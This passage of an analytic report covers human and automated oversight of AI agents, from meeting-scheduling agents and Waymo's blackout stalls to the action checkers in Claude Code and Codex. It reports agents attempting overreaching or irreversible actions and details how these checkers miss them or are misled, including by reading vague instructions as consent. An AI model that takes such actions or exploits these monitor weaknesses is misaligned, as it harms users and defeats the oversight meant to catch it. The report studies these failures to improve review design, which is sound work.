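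A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together generally did better while the automation worked, but people did worse when it broke down and they had to do the task by hand. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation (on a scale from −1 to 1) was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In that case, the correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although this figure appears to come from only two experiments.

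Most of the 18 studies used students as participants, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex real systems. If the pattern holds at the bank, an agent that lays out the evidence would leave analysts better prepared for a breakdown than one that recommends a freeze. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides similar evidence. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found the target but they made the final decision to release the weapon than they did under full automation.

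Studies of automated cars have measured how long people take to return to a task. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 mph when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and tended to be slower if they had been busy with something else. At that speed a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. A system designed for the average driver will therefore not give many of the slower ones enough time. Drivers may react faster in an emergency, but they can take the wheel before they understand the situation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, found that drivers who turn to other tasks become less aware of their surroundings.

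### Who should have the last word

Even an attentive reviewer can make a good system worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

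The share of errors caught depends heavily on whether the reviewer can overrule the automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, if either the tester or the check could have blocked a command, they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous ones. If the tester had made the final decision and behaved the same way, the rate would have dropped to 13.6%, because testers approved 800 commands that the check would have blocked. A warning from the check would probably have changed some testers' minds, but automation bias doesn't guarantee that all of them would have deferred to it, and some people learn to ignore warnings.

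The bank could therefore let an analyst add a block freely but require a reason, or a second analyst, to lift one. This would reduce misses but increase false alarms, so it suits large payments to strangers better than rent payments. For freezes, a false alarm may be the worse error, so the bank might let any single analyst refuse a freeze.

### When review works

Reviewers do best with few cases and enough time to investigate each one. They also need independent information, such as the customer's own account of a payment, and real power to refuse.

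Reviewers can lose the power to refuse without any change in the rules. If an analyst has to justify every refusal to a manager but no approvals, approving is easier. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Those engineers probably have the standing to reject a change, but they may not have the time to check whether it is sound.

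Practice would also help analysts keep up their skills. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then, and the bank could have analysts investigate some cases from the beginning without seeing the agent's verdict. It could then compare their decisions with the agent's. It could also measure d by mixing known frauds into the analysts' work. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often, so the bank should tell analysts afterwards which cases were tests.

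Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. This is consistent with its low figure for ordinary prompts, since high-stakes changes can be few enough for someone who knows the system to examine properly.

Better reviewing conditions make it worthwhile to ask a reviewer when less harm is possible. In the bank example, with a 1% chance of error, a 30-minute wait and the same cost of wrongful refusals as before, asking a reviewer who catches 60% of errors is worthwhile once the possible harm exceeds about $174,000. If the reviewer catches 5%, like the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, the possible harm must exceed about $2.1 million.

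## What happens while an agent waits for a person

Even a reviewer who catches every error is little use if the answer comes too late. The asking rule treats the wait, T, as a known number of minutes, but in practice an agent that asks an analyst can't tell whether the answer will come in a minute, in an hour or at all. The agent also has to choose what to do while it waits, and doing nothing can be the most harmful option.

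### Agents that managed meetings

In the Electric Elves project in 2000, members of a research group at the University of Southern California let software agents manage their meetings. Each person had an agent, called Friday, that tracked the person's location and could send questions to a desktop computer, a handheld device or a phone. Friday most often had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time. If not, it could postpone or cancel the meeting, or tell the others that the user wasn't coming.

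Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, report that the first version of Friday, a personal agent, learned from users' past choices when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues sat in the meeting room with no word from the missing person's agent. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. When the limit expired for one user, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Other errors weren't caused by the time limit. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples, and another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

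Users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their desktop computer and about an hour on a handheld. If a reply is equally likely in every minute, a five-minute limit expires before the user answers in 37% of desktop cases and 92% of handheld cases. So when Friday asked users who were out of the office, it usually waited five minutes and then acted without an answer.

### Planning beyond the first question

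Scerri and colleagues' solution was to make the agent plan a whole sequence in advance, such as "ask, wait until a set time, postpone the meeting, wait again, then act". To compare sequences, the agent needs to know how good the person's decision and its own are likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much waiting costs, and what a postponement costs and gains. The value of asking and then acting alone at time L is

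value = Σ P(t) · [Q_person − W(t)] + P(no reply by L) · [Q_agent − W(L)]

The sum runs over every minute t up to L. P(t) is the chance that the reply comes in minute t, Q is the value of a decision by the person or the agent, and W is the total loss from waiting until then.

If the cost of each further minute never falls and the chance of a reply never rises, finding the best L is simple. The agent should keep waiting as long as

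p · G > w

where p is the chance of a reply in the next minute, G is how much better the person's decision would be than the agent's, and w is the cost of that minute.

Suppose six colleagues are waiting in a meeting room, and getting the user's answer instead of relying on the agent Friday's guess would be worth 60 minutes of their combined time. The first minute of waiting counts as 6 minutes lost, and each later minute counts as one more than the minute before because people get more annoyed. Friday could also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes so that the colleagues can do something else while Friday waits for the reply.

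| Average reply time | Chance of a reply in the next minute | Value of waiting that minute | Longest worthwhile wait | Most that a postponement is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 63% | 37.9 | 32 minutes | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 18% | 10.9 | 5 minutes | 46 |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 1.0 | None | 13 |

If a postponement takes up 20 minutes of people's combined time, it is worthwhile only when the user takes a moderate time to reply. A user who replies within a minute doesn't need the extra time, and one who takes an hour probably won't reply before it runs out. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, where postponing was most valuable when a reply was neither very likely nor very unlikely.

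For the user at the desk, a good plan might be for Friday to ask ten minutes before the meeting, when waiting does no harm, and postpone the meeting at its starting time if there is no reply. If there is still no reply when the postponement ends, Friday waits up to five more minutes and then decides. The user has 30 minutes in all to reply, and Friday has to decide alone in only about one case in 400. Friday could ask earlier, but the closer the meeting is, the better users can judge whether they will be on time.

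A time limit makes sense if the loss from each minute of waiting grows or the chance of a reply falls. If the loss stayed at 6 per minute and the chance of a reply stayed at 18%, another minute would always be worthwhile, so Friday should never take the decision back. Silence can itself be evidence that the chance has fallen, because a user who hasn't answered at the desk for 20 minutes has probably left it.

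Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of several sequences of actions, using their own estimates of the penalties, and found that none did well in every situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, asking and then acting scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting at once, and adding a postponement roughly halved the value.

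The final version of Friday therefore calculated the best action for each of 2,800 situations that could arise around a meeting. It could postpone a meeting at most three times. Users could add their own rules, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime or to act without asking in certain situations. A fixed procedure of three lines of code gave the same results as the full planner in choosing who would give the group's research talks, because the drawbacks of each option and the pattern of replies hardly changed from one talk to the next.

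Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents, called Friday, monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. None of the earlier serious mistakes happened again, and the remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late.

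These results come from the developers' own research group, without a comparison group, and wrongly postponing a meeting does little harm. The calculations also assumed that a user who answers is always right, which a bank can't assume about its analysts. But a bank can still use the method. A short hold on a payment, like a postponed meeting, gives a person time to reply, and the bank can estimate the harm caused by the delay.

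### When many agents ask the same person

Each Friday had its own user. A bank's agents would share a few analysts, so the wait would depend mostly on how many other requests were ahead in the queue. Suppose one analyst handles a request in a minute on average, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. Then

mean wait = mean handling time · b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of the time that the analyst is busy.

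| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait before handling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 45 | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 54 requests an hour, the analyst is still idle for a tenth of the time. But the idle minutes come when no requests are waiting, and the analyst can't save them for later. Sending three more requests an hour to fill the idle time will more than double the wait.

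A surge also causes delays after it ends. If 120 requests arrive in one hour and the analyst can handle 60, the other 60 are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of these will wait another hour. If only 30 an hour arrive after that, the backlog shrinks by 30 an hour and takes two more hours to clear.

The bank can shorten the wait for its most urgent cases without delaying the others much. If a tenth of the 54 requests are urgent and the analyst always takes those first, the urgent requests wait about 1 minute on average, while the others wait about 10 minutes instead of 9. This assumes the system can identify the urgent requests.

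A large team helps even more, at least on an ordinary day. If 70 analysts share one queue and are each busy 90% of the time, the mean wait is about three seconds. Analysts start about 70% of requests immediately, and when all of them are busy, one finishes a request roughly every second. This assumes that requests arrive independently. If a single event doubles the rate of requests, the team falls behind by 56 requests every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 24 minutes.

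Robotics researchers have asked a similar question, which is how many robots one person can supervise. They call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", or how long it can work well without attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, note that a robot's fan-out is higher if it tolerates neglect and needs little time when it does ask. The usual estimate is

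fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A robot that works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. But a person with ten such robots has no time to spare, and the estimate works only if they ask neatly in turn. If they ask at random, each robot waits about 2 minutes every time it needs help. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise machines, and her colleagues therefore added waiting to the formula:

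fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a 2-minute wait, the estimate falls from 10 to 4. The wait includes time in the queue and any time before the supervisor notices that a robot needs help.

Crandall and Cummings, in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, consider together the number of robots, their level of autonomy and when that level should change. A company that uses its robots' average neglect time to decide how many supervisors to hire has considered only the number of robots. If something unusual cuts that time from 9 minutes to 1, even the optimistic formula gives a fan-out of only 2.

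### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the area. The taxis can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* claims that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. These workers respond to such requests but don't drive the cars.

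Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that a car in this situation waits until someone answers, which usually happens promptly. It said the first hours of the power cut went well, but around 5 pm requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for them. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and began clearing its cars from the streets.

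Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. This figure counts stops, about two per car, though the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes it as "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. The SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

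The city's account is mainly about how the stopped cars affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. San Francisco acknowledges that its records weren't designed to measure the cars' effects and that these can be hard to separate from the effects of the power cut.

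Slow data links probably weren't the main problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. It also says about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo doesn't say how long a request takes, but if each took a minute and all 829 cars asked once at the same moment, 70 workers would need about 12 minutes to answer them, even if they ignored every other city. A car that meets several dark lights on one trip might ask several times.

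CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a different explanation: the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. More staff would not help in that case, because the cars' requests would never reach them. Waymo says that requests overwhelmed the system. Both explanations could be true of different cars, but only a surge in requests explains why dispatchers also had to wait so long on the phone.

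### Whose failure it was

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Cummings, who has also advised the US road-safety regulator, drew a similar conclusion and called for federal rules that would require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

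In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focuses on what a car does while it waits. He argues that a car that keeps moving safely or gets itself out of the way should count as needing no human driver, while one that stops in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower category of automation. He also suspects that robotaxi companies are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle. Some of the robotaxis in the jams were blocking one another, so a worker who answered requests in order of arrival might have told a car to go while another waiting car still blocked it.

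Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, blamed the reliance on people. He thought the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human involvement would have been safer. The number of junctions the cars crossed without confirmation gives his view some support. But that number comes from Waymo, and those successful crossings don't show that the cars would have been safe without confirmation at the junctions where they requested it, which may have been harder.

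How often remote workers answered "no", and how often that answer was right, would show whether the confirmations were worth the wait. Under the asking rule, if workers almost always said "yes", the confirmations prevented little harm and were not worth a long wait. Waymo hasn't published these figures. Workers can also make a car's decision worse. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

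### More decisive cars

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask remote staff for confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and now wanted the cars to drive "more decisively" in a power cut. The company can mark a region as blacked out and send that information to every car there. Its director of product management told a city hearing in March that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase, and Waymo has added a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

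This gives the cars more autonomy at each junction, but people still have some control. People make one decision about a region instead of hundreds about junctions, and they can make it before a queue forms. But a mistake in that decision affects every car at once. If someone marks too large an area, or a junction in the area has a hazard besides the dark traffic light, nobody checks before the cars go.

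Outsiders still can't tell how large a surge Waymo could absorb. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative at a regulatory conference in January declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but it and six other companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars send requests for help. Without that rate, outsiders can't calculate how busy the workers are on a normal day.

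The regulator hasn't required such a figure for Waymo's expansion. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Staff approved the expansion in August, after the company described its procedures. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, as in San Francisco. Staff replied that road safety is the responsibility of the Department of Motor Vehicles.

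Stalled Waymo cars caused trouble in San Francisco again on the Fourth of July. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026). Proposed federal standards would also try to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency crews (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). A later, unrelated order took the cars off California's freeways after problems in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

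### When every agent asks at once

Agents ask for help when something is unusual, and an unusual event often affects all of them at once. Requests therefore surge just when human control matters most, and a team large enough for the average day can't keep up. The same event may also occupy everyone else who could have helped. On the day of the power cut, San Francisco's emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day and its fire department 58% more, so they had little time for moving taxis.

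Fraud can come in bursts too. The coordinated burst in the Coinbase study made up about a quarter of the fraud over nine weeks. A bank with just enough analysts for the average of 90 frauds a week would have been badly short-staffed that week, even before counting false alarms and calls from worried customers.

The bank could keep enough analysts for its worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. A cheaper approach is to have one senior analyst decide about a whole class of cases, such as every payment to a newly discovered network of thieves' accounts. The bank could also stop creating new requests as soon as the queue starts to grow, for example by pausing transfers to new payees. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, and the city received most reports after the suspension, between 6 and 8 pm, as one would expect if a backlog takes time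 to clear.

What an agent does by default while it waits needs particular care, because it may be harmless when one agent does it but harmful when hundreds do. One taxi that stops at a junction is a nuisance, but many can block ambulances, buses and each other. When many agents wait at once, k in the asking rule, the harm from each minute's delay, rises along with T. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach a remote worker in time, but this works only while there is space at the side of the road.

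If a bank holds 5,000 doubtful payments for an hour on the last day of the month, it may delay rents and wages across a city, and customers' calls will take up the time of the people who could release the money. The bank might therefore release small payments automatically once the queue passes a certain length. But a thief who learned this rule could flood the queue with suspicious-looking payments to trigger it, so the bank should probably limit automatic release to payees the customer has paid before.

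## Can the system tell which decisions need care?

When there are more requests than analysts can review, the bank has to choose which cases they see, and a poor choice can lose it most of the gain from a split design. In the earlier example, the bank gained about $721 per payment by reviewing only the tenth of its payments that carried a 9.1% risk. This assumed it could identify exactly those payments. If half of the payments it reviewed were safe instead, the gain would fall to about $312. If it picked a tenth at random, it would lose about $14 per payment compared with reviewing none.

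The bank could decide which actions need care using a fixed rule about kinds of action, a model's confidence, a separate model that checks the action, or the agent's requests for help.

### Rules about kinds of action

A fixed rule takes almost no time to apply, and people can read it before it is used. Claude Code goes through such rules first. It can read files without a check because reading changes nothing. Users can also write "deny" rules, which block matching actions in every mode.

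Rules work well when the kind of action is a good guide to the possible harm, as with freezing an account. But a rule treats all actions of a kind alike, so it can't distinguish a thief's transfer from a customer's if both are for $900 to a new payee.

People also write rules too broadly. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Of all these users, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

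An instruction given in conversation is a weaker safeguard than a written rule. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" (don't send code to the shared copy), its automated check will block the action. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the check rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

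### What a confidence score has to mean

A confidence score can distinguish between two payments of the same kind, but the bank needs the score to be calibrated before using it in the asking rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns many cases a 70% chance of being positive. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of those cases turn out positive. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence score is 90% is overconfident, so a system that relies on it will act when it should pause.

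With the earlier costs, the bank should ask the good reviewer whenever the chance of an error is above about 1.2%. Suppose its agent estimates a 0.5% chance of error for each of 1,000 payments. If about 5 are wrong, the agent is calibrated and the bank was right not to ask. If 50 are wrong, the true chance was 5%, and the bank lost about $3,490 per payment on average by not asking. That loss came from a gap of only 4.5 percentage points between the agent's confidence (99.5%) and its accuracy (95%).

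The bank needs a lot of data to notice this kind of error. Among 100 payments, it would expect 0.5 errors at a rate of 0.5% and 1.2 at the threshold of 1.2%, and it couldn't tell these apart. Among 10,000 payments, it would expect 50 and 120, which it could tell apart.

If 1% of payments contain errors, an agent that gives every payment a 1% chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which payments to review. If the bank can review 50 payments a day and an error would do the same harm in each, even uncalibrated scores will do, as long as they rank the riskiest payments first. The bank needs accurate probabilities when the harms differ. For example, a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million is a larger expected loss than a 4% chance of losing $100,000, but if the true chance in the first case is 0.3%, it is the smaller one.

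A model's estimate may also depend on things other than the evidence. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum et al., 2026), language models reviewing code changed their stated probability of failure by up to 9.6 percentage points when told what errors would cost, although the code and evidence stayed the same. If the bank's agent raises its estimate because an error would be expensive, and the bank then multiplies that estimate by the cost, it counts the cost twice. The bank would do better to ask the agent only for the probability and leave the costs to a separate program.

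### A quick filter and a slower second look

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate model checks Claude Code's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code can read and search files without this check, and can also edit files inside the project, since developers can review those edits later in the version history. Narrow rules the user has written still apply, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones. The model checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and delegation to other agents.

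The model first gives a one-token verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows will run. If it flags an action, it rereads the same material and reasons before deciding again.

The checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the checker to a bad decision. It also removed the contents of files and websites, which may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. But when Anthropic included the removed material, the checker did worse on a test of overreaching actions.

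These are the error rates Anthropic published:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Nearly all of the 10,000 actions were presumably harmless, so about 850 of them had to wait for reasoning. The reasoning released about 810 of these, or 95% of the false alarms, and left 40 blocked. It also released some actions that the filter had been right to flag. The filter caught 93.4% of the overreaching actions and the full check caught 83%, so the share of correct alarms that the reasoning released was

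(93.4 − 83) / 93.4 ≈ 11%

As in any serial design, the later stage can't catch what the filter lets through, so the full check will miss at least the 6.6% that the filter misses, however much Anthropic improves the reasoning. It therefore makes sense to tune the filter to block too much.

The value of the second look depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the filter alone would stop about 9.3 of them and block about 850 harmless ones, so only about one block in 90 would be justified. The full check would stop about 8.3 and block 40 harmless actions, so about one block in six would be justified. The second look would let through about one more dangerous action but avoid 810 wrongful blocks. It is worthwhile if a dangerous action does less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks, which is plausible for one developer's test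 files but not for the database that a company's customers depend on.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It considers the 17% a big improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for people who carefully approve each action. It says auto mode is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Fifty-two actions

The estimate of 17% comes from about nine misses. With a sample of 52, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 11% above is shakier still, since it rests on five or six actions. (The filter's 6.6% works out at 3.4 actions, so it is presumably an average over several runs.)

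The sample is small because Anthropic could include only dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in real sessions and that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. It excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and a model may be most likely to miss those too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's instruction to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. The bank's system would make the same error if it treated a customer's remark that "my son's payments are fine" as consent to empty the account into a new one in the son's name. Such an action is premature, even if the agent has all the facts, because nobody authorised it. Longer reasoning may make this error more likely because it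 gives the model more chances to mistake something for permission.

When an action is blocked, Claude Code receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 blocks by accident. When a session reaches the limit much sooner, either the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't or the checker lacks information about the company's systems. The limit is a separate escalation signal that doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

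### Later versions of the check

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, citing among other evidence the study in which paid testers caught few dangerous commands. According to Anthropic, by late November it was the default on every plan for people working in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Scripted runs still start in manual mode. Because nobody is there to answer a prompt, the software refuses actions that need approval unless the developers have arranged for approval in advance.

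The check itself has also changed. The checker should now never approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside, even if the user asks. It also receives more facts, such as whether code is going to a public destination or whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic then strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

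Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't an estimate for real use. The 17% isn't an estimate for the current check, which uses a newer model by default. If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, so a technical failure causes a delay but doesn't let an unchecked action through.

### OpenAI's boundary and reviewer

OpenAI took a different approach with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which OpenAI released in April. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted workspace where it can read files, edit a particular folder and run local commands without approval. It must request approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as reach the network. Auto-review sends that request to a separate agent instead of the user.

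In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to a reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, or 240 times as often, which is consistent with OpenAI's general figure of roughly 200.

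Here the sandbox filters actions, and a reasoning model reviews any that cross the sandbox's boundary. The fast check is therefore a fixed rule, whereas in Claude Code it is partly a model's quick judgement. Both designs seem to send 7% to 9% of actions to slower reasoning, although the companies may count actions differently.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved. The other 0.9% may include a few correct refusals as well as false alarms, because people who approve prompts out of habit will also approve some bad ones.

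In OpenAI's test on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible, and approved nearly one in ten. This doesn't show that it is better than the Claude Code check, because that check's 17% comes from real cases. OpenAI's figure also excludes actions inside the sandbox, such as Codex ruining files in its own folder, because they don't trigger a review. Trębacz and colleagues say that people found ways to mislead the reviewer in tests, that it offers no guarantees, and that it isn't meant to protect against an agent that deliberately hides its aims. Outside researchers, including Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Shall We Approve?*, have also reported failures of such checks.

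OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a checker should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, and can look things up. This reviewer could confirm that a job number is real, but the agent's account of its own actions might also persuade it. Anthropic's evidence for showing the checker less comes from one test of one model.

A user who thinks the reviewer was wrong can approve the refused action for a single retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, taking that approval into account, but can still refuse if the organisation's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. A bank might want the same arrangement, so that a hurried analyst's approval couldn't release a payment that the bank's rules forbid.

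### Handing over to a stronger model

In *Multi-Head Latent Control*, Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used signals from inside a language model, rather than a separate reviewer, to judge whether the model could handle a task. They trained a small add-on to predict this from the model's hidden states, which are long lists of numbers it computes as it writes. If the add-on's score was below 0.8, a larger model took over.

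They tried this on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on an Android phone, with two pairs of models:

| | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model with handover | Saving compared with large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 47% | 58% | 60% | 90.7% |
| Second pair | 51% | 59% | 56% | 85.8% |

The first three columns show the share of tasks completed, and the saving is on the cost of using the large model. In the first pair, the large model handled 300 of about 4,000 calls. The combination did slightly better than the large model alone, but the two-point difference could be chance. In the second pair, the handover kept about five eighths of the large model's advantage.

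Ghasemabadi and colleagues treat the small model as free because it can run on the user's own machine, and the savings are in money, not time. They trained the add-on on tasks with known answers, so a bank that wanted one would need thousands of past cases with confirmed outcomes. The threshold doesn't have to be 0.8. Raising it hands over more tasks, which improves the results and costs more.

A second add-on predicts whether the model should ask for more information, use a tool, or give up because it can't do the task as things stand. A stronger model may not help in these cases. For example, if a payment is suspicious only because nobody knows why the customer made it, the bank needs to call the customer rather than use a larger model.

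### When the agent asks

An agent can also stop and ask without any add-on. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls*. Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%.

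This is encouraging, because an agent that asked equally often on every task would not help identify which cases need care. But a complex request also has more details to settle, so Claude might ask more often even if it couldn't tell when it was about to make a mistake. To test that, researchers could make the agent carry on without an answer and check whether it makes more mistakes at the points where it tried to ask. An agent that has completely misunderstood a request may still not ask, because nothing seems unclear to it.

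Clarifying questions would help most with the errors that the automated check handles worst. If a user says "clean up the PR" and the agent asks "Do you want me to overwrite the shared history?", the user can resolve the doubt about consent in a few seconds. Anthropic notes that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. The February figures predate auto mode, so they may overstate how often Claude asks now. Asking fewer questions reduces interruptions, but the checker then has to infer what the user would have said.

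### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

A bank can count how many of its escalated cases needed attention. Finding the cases it should have escalated but didn't is much harder. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and a filter misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones, only about one in 14,000 of the actions that pass the filter is dangerous. An analyst who rechecked 1,000 of the passed actions at random would probably find nothing, whether the filter was good or mediocre.

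The bank can learn more from customers' complaints, because it can trace each one to the payment's score and see whether the agent was unsure or confidently wrong. If the agent was unsure, a lower threshold would have caught the theft. If it was confident, the bank needs a signal that doesn't depend on the score, such as the size of the payment. Planted test cases would give quicker results, but only for the kinds of theft the bank has already thought of.

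## Fast automated systems acting on one another

A bank can test each of its agents separately, find that each decides well, and still suffer a failure that no single agent would have caused. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and they can react to one another faster than any analyst can follow.

### Reviewers who share their mistakes

Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of fraudulent payments, and a payment goes through only if all three approve it. If their errors are independent, they let through 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of the fraud. If they are identical copies reading the same evidence, they all miss the same payments and let through 10%, so the bank pays for two extra reviewers that catch no additional fraud.

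Most groups of reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple way to model this is to assume that in a share c of cases the reviewers all decide alike, and in the rest they err independently. If each of n reviewers misses a share m of the fraud, then

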